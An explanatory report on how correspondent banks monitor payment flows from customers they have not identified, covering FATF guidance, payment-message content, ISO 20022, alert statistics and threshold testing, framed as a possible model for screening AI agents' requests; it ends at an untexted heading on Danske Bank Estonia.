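# Monitoring payment flows when a bank does not know the customers behind them, and what it suggests for screening AI agents' requests

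## How a bank comes to process payments for customers it does not know

In correspondent banking, one bank provides banking services to another, most often so that the second bank can make payments abroad. A bank without access to a foreign country's payment systems opens an account with a bank that has access, and sends its customers' payments through that account. The bank that provides the account is called the correspondent bank, and its direct customer, the bank that holds the account, is called the respondent bank. Large international banks act as correspondents for thousands of other banks, according to *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016) by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing.

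A correspondent moves money for people and companies it has never identified. These underlying customers bank with the respondent, and the correspondent knows them only as names on payments. Regulators still expect the correspondent to help keep criminal money out of the system. It does this mainly through payment-flow monitoring, which means examining the payments that pass through a respondent's account for patterns the correspondent does not expect.

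Companies that run AI agents face a similar difficulty. A task may reach an agent through a platform, a reseller or another agent, and the company running the agent often cannot see who first asked for it. Whether payment-flow monitoring is a good model for these companies depends on how well it works for banks, which depends on how much a correspondent bank can see.

### One payment, from Tbilisi to Oregon

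Suppose a furniture maker in Tbilisi owes $40,000 to a timber supplier in Oregon. The furniture maker has an account at a small Georgian bank, which checked the company's identity when it opened the account. The company tells the bank to pay the supplier, and the bank takes the money from the company's account. The Georgian bank cannot deliver dollars to Oregon by itself, because it does not belong to the American systems that banks use to settle dollar payments with one another. But it has a dollar account at a large bank in New York.

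So the Georgian bank sends the New York bank a payment message, usually over Swift, a network that carries instructions between banks but does not move money. In the message, the Georgian bank asks the New York bank to pay $40,000 to the supplier's account in Oregon and names the furniture maker as the payer. The New York bank deducts the sum from the Georgian bank's account and sends it through an American payment system to the supplier's bank, which credits the supplier.

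The New York bank records all of this as a debit to the Georgian bank's account. The furniture maker has no account in New York and has signed nothing there. The New York bank knows it only from a few fields of text that the Georgian bank filled in. An hour later, the same account may carry a student's tuition fees or a payment from a front company laundering the proceeds of a fraud, and the New York bank will record these as debits to the Georgian bank too.

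FATF divides the work of checking among the banks in the chain. FATF's *Draft Recommendation 16 Guidance for consultation* explains its standard on the information that must travel with a payment. The payer's bank must verify the payer's details on cross-border payments above a small threshold, and the payee's bank must verify the payee. The New York bank is an intermediary between them, and its duties concern the message more than the people. It must pass on the required information unaltered and take reasonable steps to notice when information is missing, for instance by checking automatically for empty fields or sampling payments afterwards. It also needs a policy for deciding when to execute, reject or suspend an incomplete payment. FATF does not want intermediaries to reject every incomplete payment, because some gaps may be harmless, such as a name cut short by an old computer system.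 Repeated and unexplained omissions by the same bank are a reason to refuse.

Countries implement these standards through their own laws, which differ in detail. In the United States, certain information must accompany transfers of $3,000 or more, according to Mondaq's *FATF revises AML standards for certain funds transfers*. The furniture maker's payment would fall well within this rule.

The New York bank therefore relies on what the Georgian bank tells it about the furniture maker and what the Oregon bank tells it about the supplier. It can compare both names with sanctions lists, as banks routinely do. This check catches a listed person who pays under the listed name, but it does not confirm that the name in the message belongs to the person who controls the money.

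### A second bank behind the first

The chain can be longer. Suppose the furniture maker banks instead with a provincial savings bank that is too small to have a dollar account in New York. The savings bank holds an account with the Tbilisi bank and sends its customers' foreign payments there, and the Tbilisi bank forwards them to New York through its own account. The savings bank is now a nested bank, meaning that it reaches the correspondent through the respondent's account. This arrangement is legitimate. *Financial Crime Principles for Correspondent Banking* (2022), from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, gives the ordinary example of a regional savings bank that offers correspondent services to the local savings banks in its area.

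The longer chain puts another bank between the New York bank and the one that knows the furniture maker. In the shorter chain, the New York bank could ask the Tbilisi bank, which had identified the company. Now the Tbilisi bank's customer is the savings bank, and only the savings bank has identified the company. The New York bank has no contract with the savings bank and may know little about how carefully it works. The Tbilisi bank is in roughly the same position with the savings bank's customers as the New York bank is with the customers of its own respondents.

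FATF permits nesting under certain conditions. The respondent should tell the correspondent that the nested relationships exist and where the nested banks do business, and it should include every party in its payment instructions. The correspondent should understand how the respondent controls the nested banks, including whether it reviews their transactions manually or automatically and whether it has the resources to do so. The Wolfsberg Group likewise asks the correspondent to consider the scale and location of the nested banks and how far the respondent examines their controls. But it asks the correspondent only to take reasonable steps to understand the types of institution behind the respondent, which is much less than assessing each one.

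FATF also expects correspondents to have ways of detecting nested banks that a respondent has not disclosed. This is harder because, if the Tbilisi bank leaves the savings bank out of the message, the furniture maker looks like one of the Tbilisi bank's own customers. The correspondent then has only indirect clues, such as a run of payers from towns where the Tbilisi bank has no branch.

### What the correspondent must know, and what it need not

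For some years banks were unsure whether a correspondent had to identify its respondents' customers, a supposed duty the industry called "know your customer's customer". A committee at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) reported that banks gave this uncertainty, along with rising costs, as a main reason for cutting back their correspondent relationships. Some banks were ending relationships with whole countries or classes of customer to avoid the risk instead of managing it, which bankers call de-risking. FATF issued its 2016 guidance to counter this.

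FATF writes in its guidance that there is "no expectation, intention or requirement" that a correspondent carry out customer due diligence on its respondent's customers. Customer due diligence means identifying a customer, verifying the identity from reliable sources and understanding what the customer wants the account for. Under the guidance, the New York bank must do this for the Georgian bank, which is its own customer, but not for the furniture maker. The guidance is not binding, and national authorities can still regulate correspondent banking as they see fit. But FATF was stating what its Recommendations require, and countries base their laws on those.

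The rule spares a correspondent with thousands of respondents from having to identify, from abroad, a vast number of people whom other banks have already identified in person. FATF instead asks the correspondent to know the respondent well. The correspondent must verify who the respondent is and who ultimately owns it. It must also satisfy itself that the respondent is not a shell bank, meaning a bank that has no real presence in the country that licensed it and does not belong to a supervised group. It should learn which kinds of customer the respondent means to serve through the account, what volume and value of payments to expect, how well the respondent's home authorities supervise it, and whether they have ever investigated it. It should assess the respondent's controls against money laundering and confirm that an independent auditor examines them. For riskier relationships, it might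 also interview the respondent's compliance staff or visit. A senior manager has to approve each new cross-border relationship. Because FATF regards cross-border correspondent banking as inherently riskier than domestic, it rules out simplified checks wherever the respondent's customers are making payments through the account.

The correspondent then monitors the account for changes in the respondent's pattern of transactions and for departures from the terms the two banks agreed. When a payment stands out, the correspondent can ask the respondent for information about the payment or the customer behind it. FATF adds that asking does not oblige the correspondent to carry out due diligence on that customer.

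The one exception is the payable-through account, which the respondent's customers use directly, for example by writing cheques on it. Under Recommendation 13, the FATF standard on correspondent banking, the correspondent must be satisfied that the respondent has carried out due diligence on those customers and can provide the results on request. Under the 2016 guidance, the correspondent should also be able to identify the ultimate user of the account. The respondent still does the identifying, but FATF expects the correspondent to know more about the underlying customers the closer they come to operating the account themselves.

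The design assumes that the respondent identifies its customers properly and that, if it does not, the correspondent will be able to see the failure, either in its assessment of the respondent or in the flow of payments. The likelihood of seeing it in the flow depends on what the payment messages contain.

### What a payment message contains and what it leaves out

A message for the furniture maker's payment would include the names and account numbers of the payer and payee, the banks involved, the date, the currency and the amount. It would probably also include the furniture maker's address, and it might include a purpose, which can be as little as an invoice number or the word "timber".

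The Wolfsberg Group is frank about how little a bank can learn from this. A correspondent typically has no direct relationship with the underlying parties, and it "will not be in a position to verify identity or to understand fully" what the transaction is, particularly when it handles electronic transfers or cheques. In the same document the group describes the correspondent as the respondent's "agent or conduit". The Wolfsberg Group speaks for banks, which have an interest in a narrow account of what anyone can fairly expect of them. On this point, however, FATF's guidance bears it out from the other side. FATF lists the questions a correspondent might put to a respondent about a payment that stands out, and the list amounts to an inventory of what the message did not contain:

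- how long the customer has been with the respondent, and whether the respondent rates it as high-risk
- what the customer uses its account for
- who owns the customer, and whether it has a parent company
- where the customer's money came from
- whether the payment is consistent with the customer's past transactions
- why the customer is paying this counterparty, how the two are related, and what goods or services are changing hands

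The furniture maker's payment could have serious problems that the message would not show. The company's account might have been dormant until last week. The $40,000 might have arrived the day before from six strangers. The company might be sending twenty similar payments this month through a different New York bank, where the Georgian bank holds a second dollar account. In each case, the first New York bank would see only a furniture maker paying a timber supplier a plausible sum.

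The Georgian bank's records would show all of these things. The Basel Committee's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing* (2026), guidelines from the global committee of bank supervisors, lists what a bank should consider about its own customers, including their background and business activities, their sources of income and wealth, the purpose of their accounts and any linked accounts. The bank uses this information to build a profile of each customer, or each category of customer, so that it can recognise activity that is unusual for them. The two banks' views of the payment compare as follows.

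| Information | Georgian bank (respondent) | New York bank (correspondent) |
|---|---|---|
| Payer's name and account | Yes, and it has verified the identity | Yes, as the Georgian bank wrote them |
| Payer's owners | Yes, from its own checks | No |
| Source of the money | Sees what came into the account, and can ask | No |
| Payer's normal behaviour | Full history of the account | Only earlier payments that came through New York |
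| Payer's other accounts | Those it holds itself, and any the customer has disclosed | No |
| Reason for the payment | Can ask for the invoice | Sometimes a short text or code |
| Payments sent through other correspondents | Yes | No |
| Payments to the same payee from other banks' customers | No | Yes, where they pass through its accounts |

The New York bank has the better view only in the last row. If customers of five respondents in three countries all begin paying the same newly formed company in Oregon, the New York bank can see that the payments converge, provided that all five respondents use it, but none of the respondents can. A correspondent knows very little about any one payer but a fair amount about how payments from many banks fit together, so its monitoring is more likely to detect a suspicious pattern across many payments than a single suspicious payment.

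The middle column is also accurate only if the respondent checks its customers and shares what it finds. The New York bank will not learn from the respondent where the furniture maker's money came from if the respondent never asked, or if the respondent's staff are helping the launderers. Nesting also reduces what the respondent knows. When the savings bank is in the chain, it has most of the knowledge listed in that column, and the Tbilisi bank's view is much closer to the New York bank's.

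### Messages that hid the customer

Correspondents used to see less than this on many payments because banks used a method called the cover payment. Suppose the timber supplier is in Hanoi instead of Oregon, and its Vietnamese bank also keeps a dollar account in New York. The Georgian bank can then send two messages. The first goes straight to the bank in Hanoi and contains the full instruction, with payer, payee and purpose. The second, the cover, goes to the New York correspondent with an instruction to move $40,000 from the Georgian bank's account to the Vietnamese bank's account. One ordinary reason for working this way was that the bank in Hanoi learned of the payment at once, without waiting for the instruction to pass through every bank along the route.

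Until November 2009, the standard Swift cover message had fields for the banks and the amount but none for the customers. The New York bank saw only one bank paying another, as banks routinely do for their own purposes. It had no names to check against a sanctions list and no payer or payee whose pattern of payments it could follow. Some banks also removed payers' details from messages to get them past American sanctions checks. In 2009 Swift introduced a cover message with fields for the payer and payee. FATF's standard now requires originator and beneficiary information on both messages, and its draft guidance restates this.

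One legitimate kind of bank-to-bank payment still reaches the correspondent without naming the customers behind it. Two money-transfer companies in different countries may each pay out cash for the other's customers all week and then settle the difference with a single transfer. FATF calls this net settlement. Each customer's transfer must carry full information between the two companies, but the settling transfer need not, and the correspondent has no duty to break it down. FATF requires the company ordering the transfer to make sure its bank knows what the transfer is, and warns supervisors to watch for companies that use the exception to hide customers' payments. A single large transfer between two such companies gives a correspondent little to help distinguish a genuine settlement from hidden customer payments.

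### Richer messages, and how far they have come

Two reforms are now improving what intermediaries receive. One concerns the format of messages and the other their required content.

The format is ISO 20022, an international standard for financial messages. In the older Swift format, a payer's name and address commonly went together into four short lines of free text, and screening software had to work out which words were the name and which were the street. Software looking for payments to Cuba might stop a payment because the address was on Cuba Street in Wellington. ISO 20022 has separate fields for name, street, town, country and payment purpose. It also has a field for the "ultimate debtor", the party for whom the account holder is paying, which is useful when a parent company settles a subsidiary's bill or a payment firm pays on behalf of a client.

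Banks ran both formats from March 2023, and ISO 20022 became mandatory for cross-border payment instructions on 22 November 2025, according to The Paypers' *Global finance completes ISO 20022 shift for cross-border payments*. Swift's *ISO 20022 in bytes for payments* puts adoption at 97% directly after the changeover, and by August 2026 Swift was reporting more than 98%.

Those figures measure use of the new format better than the quality of the data inside it. A bank can send a message in the new format and still enter the whole address as free text. In April 2026, Swift found unstructured payer addresses in 61.2% of payments and unstructured payee information in 62.9%. Swift had intended to stop accepting such addresses after 14 November 2026. In late August, with large parts of the industry in every region unready and several national communities asking for more time, Swift deferred the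 requirement. It set no new date at the time and promised an update by December. For now, a correspondent receives well-structured data from some respondents and free text in the new format from many others.

The second reform is FATF's revision of Recommendation 16, its standard on payment transparency. Under the 2012 version, the payer's bank could choose how to describe the payer beyond a name and account number. An address would do, but so would a national identity number, a date and place of birth, or the bank's own customer number, which means nothing to a correspondent. The revision that FATF (2025) announced in June of that year removes most of this choice for person-to-person payments across borders above $1,000 or €1,000. The draft guidance spells out what must travel with the payment:

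- for the payer, a name, an account number and an address, with a date of birth if the payer is a person (the year alone will do if the full date is unavailable)
- for the payee, a name, an account number, and a country and town
- for a company on either side, an official identifier if it has one

Below the threshold, names and account numbers are enough, and banks need not verify them unless they suspect money laundering or terrorist financing.

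The revision also specifies that a payment chain begins at the institution that takes the customer's instruction. FATF wanted this because payment firms increasingly collect money in one country and pay it out in another through domestic systems, which can make one cross-border payment look like several domestic ones and hide its country of origin. The revision gives the payee's bank the new task of checking for payments going to someone other than the intended recipient. The intermediary's duties do not change.

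FATF expects countries to have the revised standard in place by the end of 2030, a date it kept when it consulted on the draft guidance from June to August 2026 (FATF, 2026). In the meantime, some domestic payment systems cannot carry all the required data. If a cross-border payment loses information while passing through one of them, the intermediary must keep for five years its own record of what it received. The ISO 20022 message format also needs to change, because it currently combines date of birth with place of birth, and FATF decided against requiring the place. RUSI's *Getting the Financial Action Task Force’s Travel Rule Right*, a commentary from a London security think tank, argues that the real test will be how countries interpret and implement the text.

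If every bank complied, the New York bank would have a verified address for the furniture maker, a company identifier it could look up in a public register, and perhaps a purpose code. Its sanctions checks would produce fewer false matches, and it could more reliably recognise the same payer or payee across different respondents' accounts, which would strengthen the one advantage it has. But it still would not know where the $40,000 came from, what the furniture maker normally does with its account, or what the company sends through other banks. Better messages describe the parties more exactly but add little about their conduct, which the correspondent would still have to infer from the flow of payments.

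### Alerts and errors

Such inference can flag legitimate activity or miss illicit activity. An alert is a payment, party or pattern that the monitoring system marks for a person to review. An alert on legitimate activity is a false alarm, or false positive. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. The detection rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of illicit activity that raises an alert. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate activity that raises one. It is easily confused with the share of alerts that are false, which can be far larger. The base rate is the share of all activity that is illicit before any screening. When it is very low, even a system that rarely flags legitimate activity can produce mostly false alarms.

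## How expected activity is set and unusual payments are flagged

A bank can look for crime in its payments by searching for patterns that criminals often use, such as many accounts sending money to one foreign payee, or by looking for customers who stop behaving as they usually do. In *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, Redhead (2021) drew on 63 interviews with specialists in fields such as compliance, regulation and law enforcement, and found that most banks search for known patterns and some also watch for changes in behaviour. He considers a change easier to find because the bank already knows how its customer normally behaves, whereas it has to recognise criminal patterns using only its own data.

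A correspondent uses both methods, but the customer whose normal behaviour it knows is another bank. That bank's activity combines the payments of thousands of people and companies, so a criminal among them may barely change the total. Most of the correspondent's monitoring therefore involves breaking the total into parts small enough for such a change to show.

### Writing down what to expect

Before the first payment arrives, the correspondent draws up an expected activity profile, which records what the account is for and what should pass through it. FATF wants the correspondent to understand the volume, value and nature of the planned transactions, the types of customer involved, and how far the respondent rates the transactions as high-risk.

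Suppose the New York bank opens an account for a mid-sized commercial bank in Lima. After some discussion, it might record these expectations:

- about 20,000 outgoing payments a month, worth about $400 million in total
- mostly importers paying suppliers in the United States, China and Brazil, with some families paying school fees abroad
- smaller flows to about 15 other countries, none of them receiving more than 3% of the payments
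- no nested banks

The Wolfsberg Group asks the correspondent to judge whether such expectations are reasonable and to refer back to them throughout the relationship. The New York bank could compare the $400 million forecast with the Lima bank's published accounts and the size of Peru's import trade. If the forecast far exceeded what the Lima bank's business could support, the New York bank would have reason to ask questions before opening the account.

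The two banks may also sign an agreement that limits the types or volumes of payment, or bars other banks from using the account. American rules do not require one, according to FFIEC's *Due Diligence Programs for Correspondent Accounts for Foreign Financial Institutions*. (The FFIEC, or Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, publishes the manual that American bank examiners use.) An agreement simplifies some of the monitoring. If the Lima bank has promised not to serve nested banks, a single payment from one is a breach, and the New York bank can recognise it without statistics.

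American regulations require the correspondent to review the account periodically against its type, purpose and anticipated activity. According to the FFIEC manual, the review need not ordinarily cover every transaction, but it must be thorough enough to show whether the nature and volume of the activity match what the correspondent learned about the account. Riskier accounts need more frequent and extensive reviews. FATF also wants the correspondent to consider the respondent's past conduct, especially any failure to answer earlier questions, when deciding how closely to monitor the account.

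### Grouping the payments

A list of 20,000 payments in order of date is nearly useless for this purpose. The monitoring system therefore adds them up in several ways:

- by respondent, which gives the totals to compare with the profile
- by underlying customer
- by counterparty, meaning the person or company at the other end, and that party's bank
- by country

Swift (2021) describes a commercial tool for correspondent banks that starts from the whole flow of payments with each counterparty bank, checks for risky parties and unusual behaviour, and alerts staff to the flows that deserve a manual review.

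The correspondent can easily add up payments by respondent, because the respondent has an account with it, but adding them up by underlying customer is much harder because it has to recognise the customer from the text of the message. If the Lima bank writes a customer's name in full on some payments and abbreviates it on others, the New York bank's system may count one large payer as two smaller ones. Account numbers and company identifiers make this less likely. Some messages don't name the customer, and the Basel Committee gives "one of my customers" as an example of a meaningless entry.

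The data can also go missing inside the correspondent. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the territory's banks, reviewed how they design and run their monitoring systems. Its *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024) notes that a few banks had failed to account for critical data when they changed their core banking systems. Such a failure can leave long and significant gaps in monitoring. Staff would see fewer alerts and could easily mistake this for a fall in suspicious activity.

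### Comparing with the past and with similar banks

Once the system has grouped the payments, the correspondent can compare each group with its own past. A common measure is the standard score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is this month's figure, μ is the average of past months, and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how far a typical month falls from the average. If the Lima bank's monthly total has averaged $400 million with a standard deviation of $30 million, a month of $475 million has a score of 2.5. If monthly totals followed a normal distribution, a score above 3 would occur by chance about once in 740 months.

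Payment totals seldom follow expected activity closely. A few very large payments can dominate a month, and importers may buy far more before Christmas than after. The correspondent bank can allow for the season by comparing November with earlier Novembers, but this leaves only a few months to compare.

For a country's share of the payments, the usual formula is:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

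Here p is the country's share this month, p₀ is its usual share, and n is the number of payments. The denominator is the standard error, roughly how far the share would drift from month to month by chance alone. The formula assumes simple random sampling, which means that the country of each payment doesn't depend on any other payment.

A new respondent has no past activity to compare its payments with, so the correspondent also needs to know how similar banks behave. Banks in Hong Kong commonly group customers by characteristics such as business, size and transactions, then divide each group by risk rating and set stricter thresholds for riskier customers. Every customer in each resulting segment has the same thresholds, according to HKMA's *Transaction Monitoring, Screening and Suspicious Transaction Reporting* (2023).

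The choice of group matters. Suppose the New York bank puts the Lima bank in the same group as a village savings bank that sends $3 million a month, and sets an alert for any increase above $50 million. The savings bank could send ten times its usual amount without raising an alert. If the New York bank lowered the limit to suit the savings bank, the Lima bank's normal fluctuations would constantly raise alerts. HKMA's review found that poor grouping led to more false alarms in some cases and could leave higher risks unmonitored.

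Peer comparison is probably less precise for a correspondent than for a bank with ordinary customers. A retail bank can compare one dentist with hundreds of others, but the New York bank may have only six respondents that resemble the Lima bank. One unusual bank among the six would distort the average and the standard deviation. Shares and averages are fairer to compare than totals, since even similar banks differ in size.

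### Rules on volume and value

The correspondent writes rules to turn these comparisons into alerts. A rule usually specifies an amount, a period and a number of transactions, and may apply to every account or only to some. FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, another chapter of the examiners' manual, describes systems that apply one set of criteria to all accounts and then a more refined set to a particular category.

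The simplest rules compare the number of payments, their total value and their average size with the respondent's profile and past activity. Watching all three helps explain a change. If the total value rises while the number stays the same, customers are making larger payments. If the number rises and the average falls, the respondent may have taken on a money-transfer company with many small senders, or someone may be splitting a large sum into smaller payments.

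Splitting a large sum into smaller payments over several days can get it past any rule that looks at one payment or one day at a time. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and launderers often keep their deposits just below that amount. The FFIEC chapter warns that a bank may miss these deposits if its filter responds only to daily cash transactions above $10,000. A better filter adds up smaller transactions over a longer period, so that deposits of about $3,000 each are flagged once they total, say, $30,000 in 15 days. A correspondent can likewise add up the payments each named payer sends in a month.

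### Rules on counterparties

Correspondents usually combine a check for new names with a check on the amount sent, because a respondent's customers often find new suppliers. A rule might flag any payer who has not appeared in the past 12 months and who sends more than $1 million within 30 days.

Another sign is the concentration of payments on a few recipients. FFIEC's *Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing "Red Flags"* (2014) lists the use of several accounts to collect money and funnel it to a small number of foreign beneficiaries, particularly in higher-risk places. A correspondent can count how many payers send to each payee and how many respondents those payers use. A payee at the centre of a fraud would rank high on such a count, but so would a legitimate payee such as a popular university.

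Shell companies, which have no real business of their own, are harder to recognise. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Transaction Monitoring* (2021) notes that companies engage in a wider range of financial activity than most individuals do, which makes suspicious behaviour difficult to identify. It tells banks to use everything they know about a company, including who owns it, when they monitor it. The New York bank lacks that information about the Lima bank's customers and has to rely on outward signs: an address that dozens of other companies share, a stated purpose that does not fit the company's apparent trade, repeated payments in round sums, or no trace of the company online. Each sign is weak on its own, because many honest companies use their lawyer's address and have no website, but several together are more persuasive.

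The FFIEC manual gives two indicators of undisclosed nested banks. The account may carry payments to or from countries where the respondent has no known business, or the volume and frequency of payments may far exceed what the correspondent expected. An unexpectedly high number of different payers can also suggest nesting. If the Lima bank has 9,000 business customers and the New York bank counts 15,000 companies paying through the account, some of those companies must be customers of another institution.

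### Rules on countries

Bankers call the payments between two countries a corridor. When a respondent starts sending money along a corridor it has not used before, the correspondent can check whether the profile explains it. The correspondent also does its own rating of countries by risk, based partly on FATF's assessments of their controls, and may set a lower threshold for flagging payments that involve the riskier ones.

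A country's risk rating is less informative than the payer's connection to that country. The FFIEC's red flags include a third party exchanging currency for a customer and then transferring the money to places with no apparent business connection to that customer. A Peruvian fruit exporter's payment to a packaging firm in a higher-risk country may be easier to explain than its payment to a yacht dealer in a low-risk one. A correspondent bank can judge whether a connection makes sense only if it knows the payer's trade, which it often has to guess from the company's name.

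### Money that passes quickly through an account

The correspondent can see some patterns only by following money from one party to the next. It can treat the payments as a network, with each account as a point and each payment as an arrow between two points. An account that launderers use as an intermediate stop tends to receive money from several other accounts and send nearly all of it on within days.

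The correspondent can measure this by dividing the money that leaves an account within a few days by the money that came in. Suppose nine payers send a total of $1 million to a company at the Lima bank on Monday and Tuesday, and the company sends $980,000 to one payee by Thursday. The ratio is 98%. Each of the ten payments may be unremarkable, but an ordinary trading company would normally keep more of its income for wages, rent and stock.

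The New York bank has to reconstruct this flow from the account numbers in the messages it receives. If the nine payers had sent Peruvian soles through local banks, the New York bank would have seen $980,000 going out and nothing coming in. Lawyers, customs brokers and payroll firms also pass on clients' money quickly for legitimate reasons. HKMA reports that several Hong Kong banks use network analysis to look for hidden relationships when they investigate alerts from other rules.

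The Wolfsberg Group (2025) encourages banks to move beyond traditional monitoring and use machine learning responsibly, but still considers rules useful for well-defined risks, according to RegTech Analyst's *Wolfsberg calls for smarter suspicious activity monitoring*.

### Two months at the Lima bank

Suppose the Lima bank has had its account for several years, and its payments have settled at the expected level: 20,000 a month, worth $400 million, with a standard deviation of $30 million. In March a company that has never appeared before sends $6 million to two trading firms abroad, in 30 payments of $200,000. The rest of the month is perfectly average. The New York bank begins with the total:

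z = (406 − 400) / 30 = 0.2

This does not stand out, because about 42% of months would be at least this far above average if the totals followed the normal distribution. The company would have to send $90 million in an otherwise average month to reach a score of 3.

The country figures do not help much either. If both trading firms are in a country that normally receives 10% of the payments, 30 more payments raise its share by about 0.15 percentage points, which is less than one standard error.

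The company stands out, however, when the New York bank adds up payments by name. Suppose 4,000 of the Lima bank's customers sent payments that month, averaging $100,000 each, and the new company sent 60 times that average. The company has no history from which to calculate a standard score, but a rule that flags new payers sending more than $1 million in 30 days would catch it. A respondent's total can hide any one party whose payments are small compared with the normal variation in everyone else's, which may be tens of millions of dollars at a large respondent.

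In April the company is gone and the total is normal again, but Vietnam's share of the payments has risen from 2% to 5%. The Lima bank has sent 1,000 payments there instead of the usual 400. The standard error is the square root of 0.02 × 0.98 / 20,000, or about 0.1 percentage points:

z = (0.05 − 0.02) / 0.00099 ≈ 30

The increase is about 30 standard errors, which under simple random sampling is too large for chance to be a serious explanation. The New York bank asks the Lima bank about it and learns that a shoe retailer in Lima has signed a contract with a group of Vietnamese factories and pays for each delivery separately. The Lima bank sends the contract and some shipping documents, which match the payments.

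Part of the problem is that the formula assumes payments are independent, but the 600 extra payments all follow from one decision by one retailer. If payments usually came in batches of 25, each from one customer to one country, the 20,000 payments would represent only about 800 independent decisions. The standard error would be five times as large, so the increase would be about 6 standard errors instead of 30. The correspondent could avoid the assumption by calculating how much Vietnam's share has varied from month to month.

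But 6 standard errors would still raise an alert, even though the shoe contract is innocent. A better calculation measures more accurately how unusual the change is, but the correspondent would still not know why it occurred. American reporting rules also distinguish unusual activity from suspicious activity. According to the FFIEC chapter, one ground for reporting a transaction of $5,000 or more is that it is not the type the customer would normally be expected to make. This ground applies only if the bank has examined the available facts and knows of no reasonable explanation.

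The two months also show that the size of a statistical departure can be a poor guide to how concerning it is. A shoe contract changed Vietnam's share enormously. The March company moved the total by only a fifth of a standard deviation, and the New York bank still does not know what the company was doing.

### Ranking the alerts

A large correspondent bank receives more alerts than its staff can examine equally closely, and most are false, so it has to decide which to review first. It might score each alert on the size of the departure from expected activity, the countries involved and the respondent's risk rating, and add points if the respondent has ignored earlier questions. Combining alerts on the same party also makes sense. The March company might trigger separate rules for new payers, round sums and concentration, and one reviewer who sees all three alerts will understand the case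 better than three reviewers who each see one.

One Hong Kong bank in the HKMA review uses a machine-learning model to give each alert an additional risk score. Staff examine the high-scoring alerts, while the system closes the low-scoring ones and staff check only a sample of those. The bank also tracks the percentage of alerts that the system closed wrongly. This check is important because alerts that nobody reads don't help the bank catch suspicious payments.

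HKMA expects reviewers to check the customer's profile and previous alerts, and to close a case only when they are satisfied that they can explain the abnormality. It is wary of ready-made answers for closing alerts and expects reasoning specific to the customer or alert. It also treats a large, lasting backlog of alerts as a possible sign that the bank has chosen its rules, thresholds or customer groups badly.

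A payment has usually gone through by the time anyone reads the alert about it. FATF says that in practice the correspondent questions the respondent after the transaction is complete, although it suggests real-time monitoring where the risk is higher. It also says that after investigating an unusual transaction, the correspondent should review its control systems so that it can detect similar ones.

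### Setting and testing the thresholds

HKMA found no standard way of choosing a rule's threshold. Some banks set it at a certain number of standard deviations from the average of past transactions. Others use a percentile, so the rule flags, for instance, the largest 1% of amounts. Some banks first sort transactions into clusters by amount or location, then look for the clusters most likely to be unusual.

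A threshold in standard deviations can produce many alerts just because the bank makes many comparisons. If the New York bank has 2,000 respondents and tracks 25 figures for each, it makes 50,000 comparisons a month. Even if every figure followed the normal distribution and nothing was wrong, about 67 would exceed a threshold of 3 standard deviations. Real payment data includes occasional very large values, so it would probably produce more alerts.

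A percentile cutoff does not depend on the shape of the distribution, but it always flags the same proportion of payers. If the New York bank examines the top 1% of the Lima bank's 4,000 payers each month, it will review 40 of them, whether the 4,000 include no launderers or 200.

To find out whether a threshold is in the right place, banks test above and below the line. Suppose the rule for new payers has its threshold at $1 million. Analysts take a sample of payers just above it, between $1 million and $1.2 million, and another just below it, between $800,000 and $1 million. They investigate both samples as if both had raised alerts:

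| Result of the test | What the bank might do |
|---|---|
| Several suspicious cases just below the line | Lower the threshold, because the rule is missing cases |
| No suspicious cases just above the line | Consider raising it, because these alerts use up time and find nothing |
| Suspicious cases above the line and none below | Keep it where it is |

The sample size limits what the bank can conclude. If analysts examine 100 payers just below the line and find nothing suspicious, the true proportion of suspicious payers in that band could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the band contains 5,000 payers over a year, 3% would be 150 suspicious payers without an alert.

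The test also depends on whether the analysts can recognise a suspicious payer. A correspondent's analysts have little information beyond the messages and public sources, unless they ask the respondent about every payer in the sample. If they clear a shell company because nothing in the messages looks wrong, the threshold will appear to be fine.

Banks also need to check that a rule does what its designers intended. For its review, HKMA rebuilt the banks' rules from their written specifications, ran them, and compared the results with the alerts from the banks' own systems. Most of the rules worked as intended. HKMA also wants banks to review thresholds that raise no alerts, since there may be nothing to find, the threshold may be too high, or the data may never reach the rule. The Hong Kong banks reviewed their systems every 12 to 24 months, and some reviewed them sooner after a surge in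 alerts or a change in their products.

American examiners look at the same choices from outside. They identify how a bank sets and applies its expected-activity criteria and determine whether its filters are reasonable, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*. (The BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering.)

### When the past already contains the crime

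Any comparison with past activity relies on that activity having been mostly legitimate. Suppose launderers have been customers of the Lima bank since the account opened, and $60 million of the usual $400 million a month is theirs. Their money is part of the average, so a month in which they send their usual $60 million has a standard score of about zero. If they left, the total would fall by two standard deviations, which might trigger the New York bank's first alert about the total.

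Gradual growth can escape notice in a similar way. If the Lima bank's payments grew by 2% a month, they would double in about three years. But a system that compared each month with the average of the previous twelve would measure an increase of only about 13%. With a standard deviation of 7.5% of the average, as in the example, the score would be about 1.8, below the threshold of 3. The average rises with the payments, so the score would not increase.

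The FFIEC chapter warns that monitoring based only on past activity can be misleading, and gives the example of a business that cashes cheques. Such a business should be withdrawing cash to pay its customers, so large cash deposits don't fit that kind of business, even if it has made them every month for years. A bank would miss this if it looked only at the business's past activity, but would see it by comparing the business with other cheque cashers.

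A correspondent can do the equivalent by comparing the Lima bank with other banks in Peru. This works if the launderers use only the Lima bank. If they have spread their money across several Peruvian banks, the whole group will look alike, and the New York bank may conclude that such payments are normal for the country.

The original profile is a better defence against gradual growth, because the forecast of $400 million does not rise with the payments. The New York bank would notice when the total reached $500 million, provided that nobody had changed the forecast. But changing the forecast is also the quickest way to get rid of alerts. The FFIEC chapter therefore recommends that banks define clearly who may change an expected activity profile, limit access to the monitoring system, and generally require the compliance officer or senior management to approve changes.

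But much of the profile comes from the respondent. If the Lima bank's managers knew about the launderers when the account opened, they could have included the $60 million in their forecast and described the customers as importers. The payments would then match the profile, and the New York bank would have to learn from some other source that the customers were not importers.

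## Questioning the respondent, and what happened at Danske Bank Estonia

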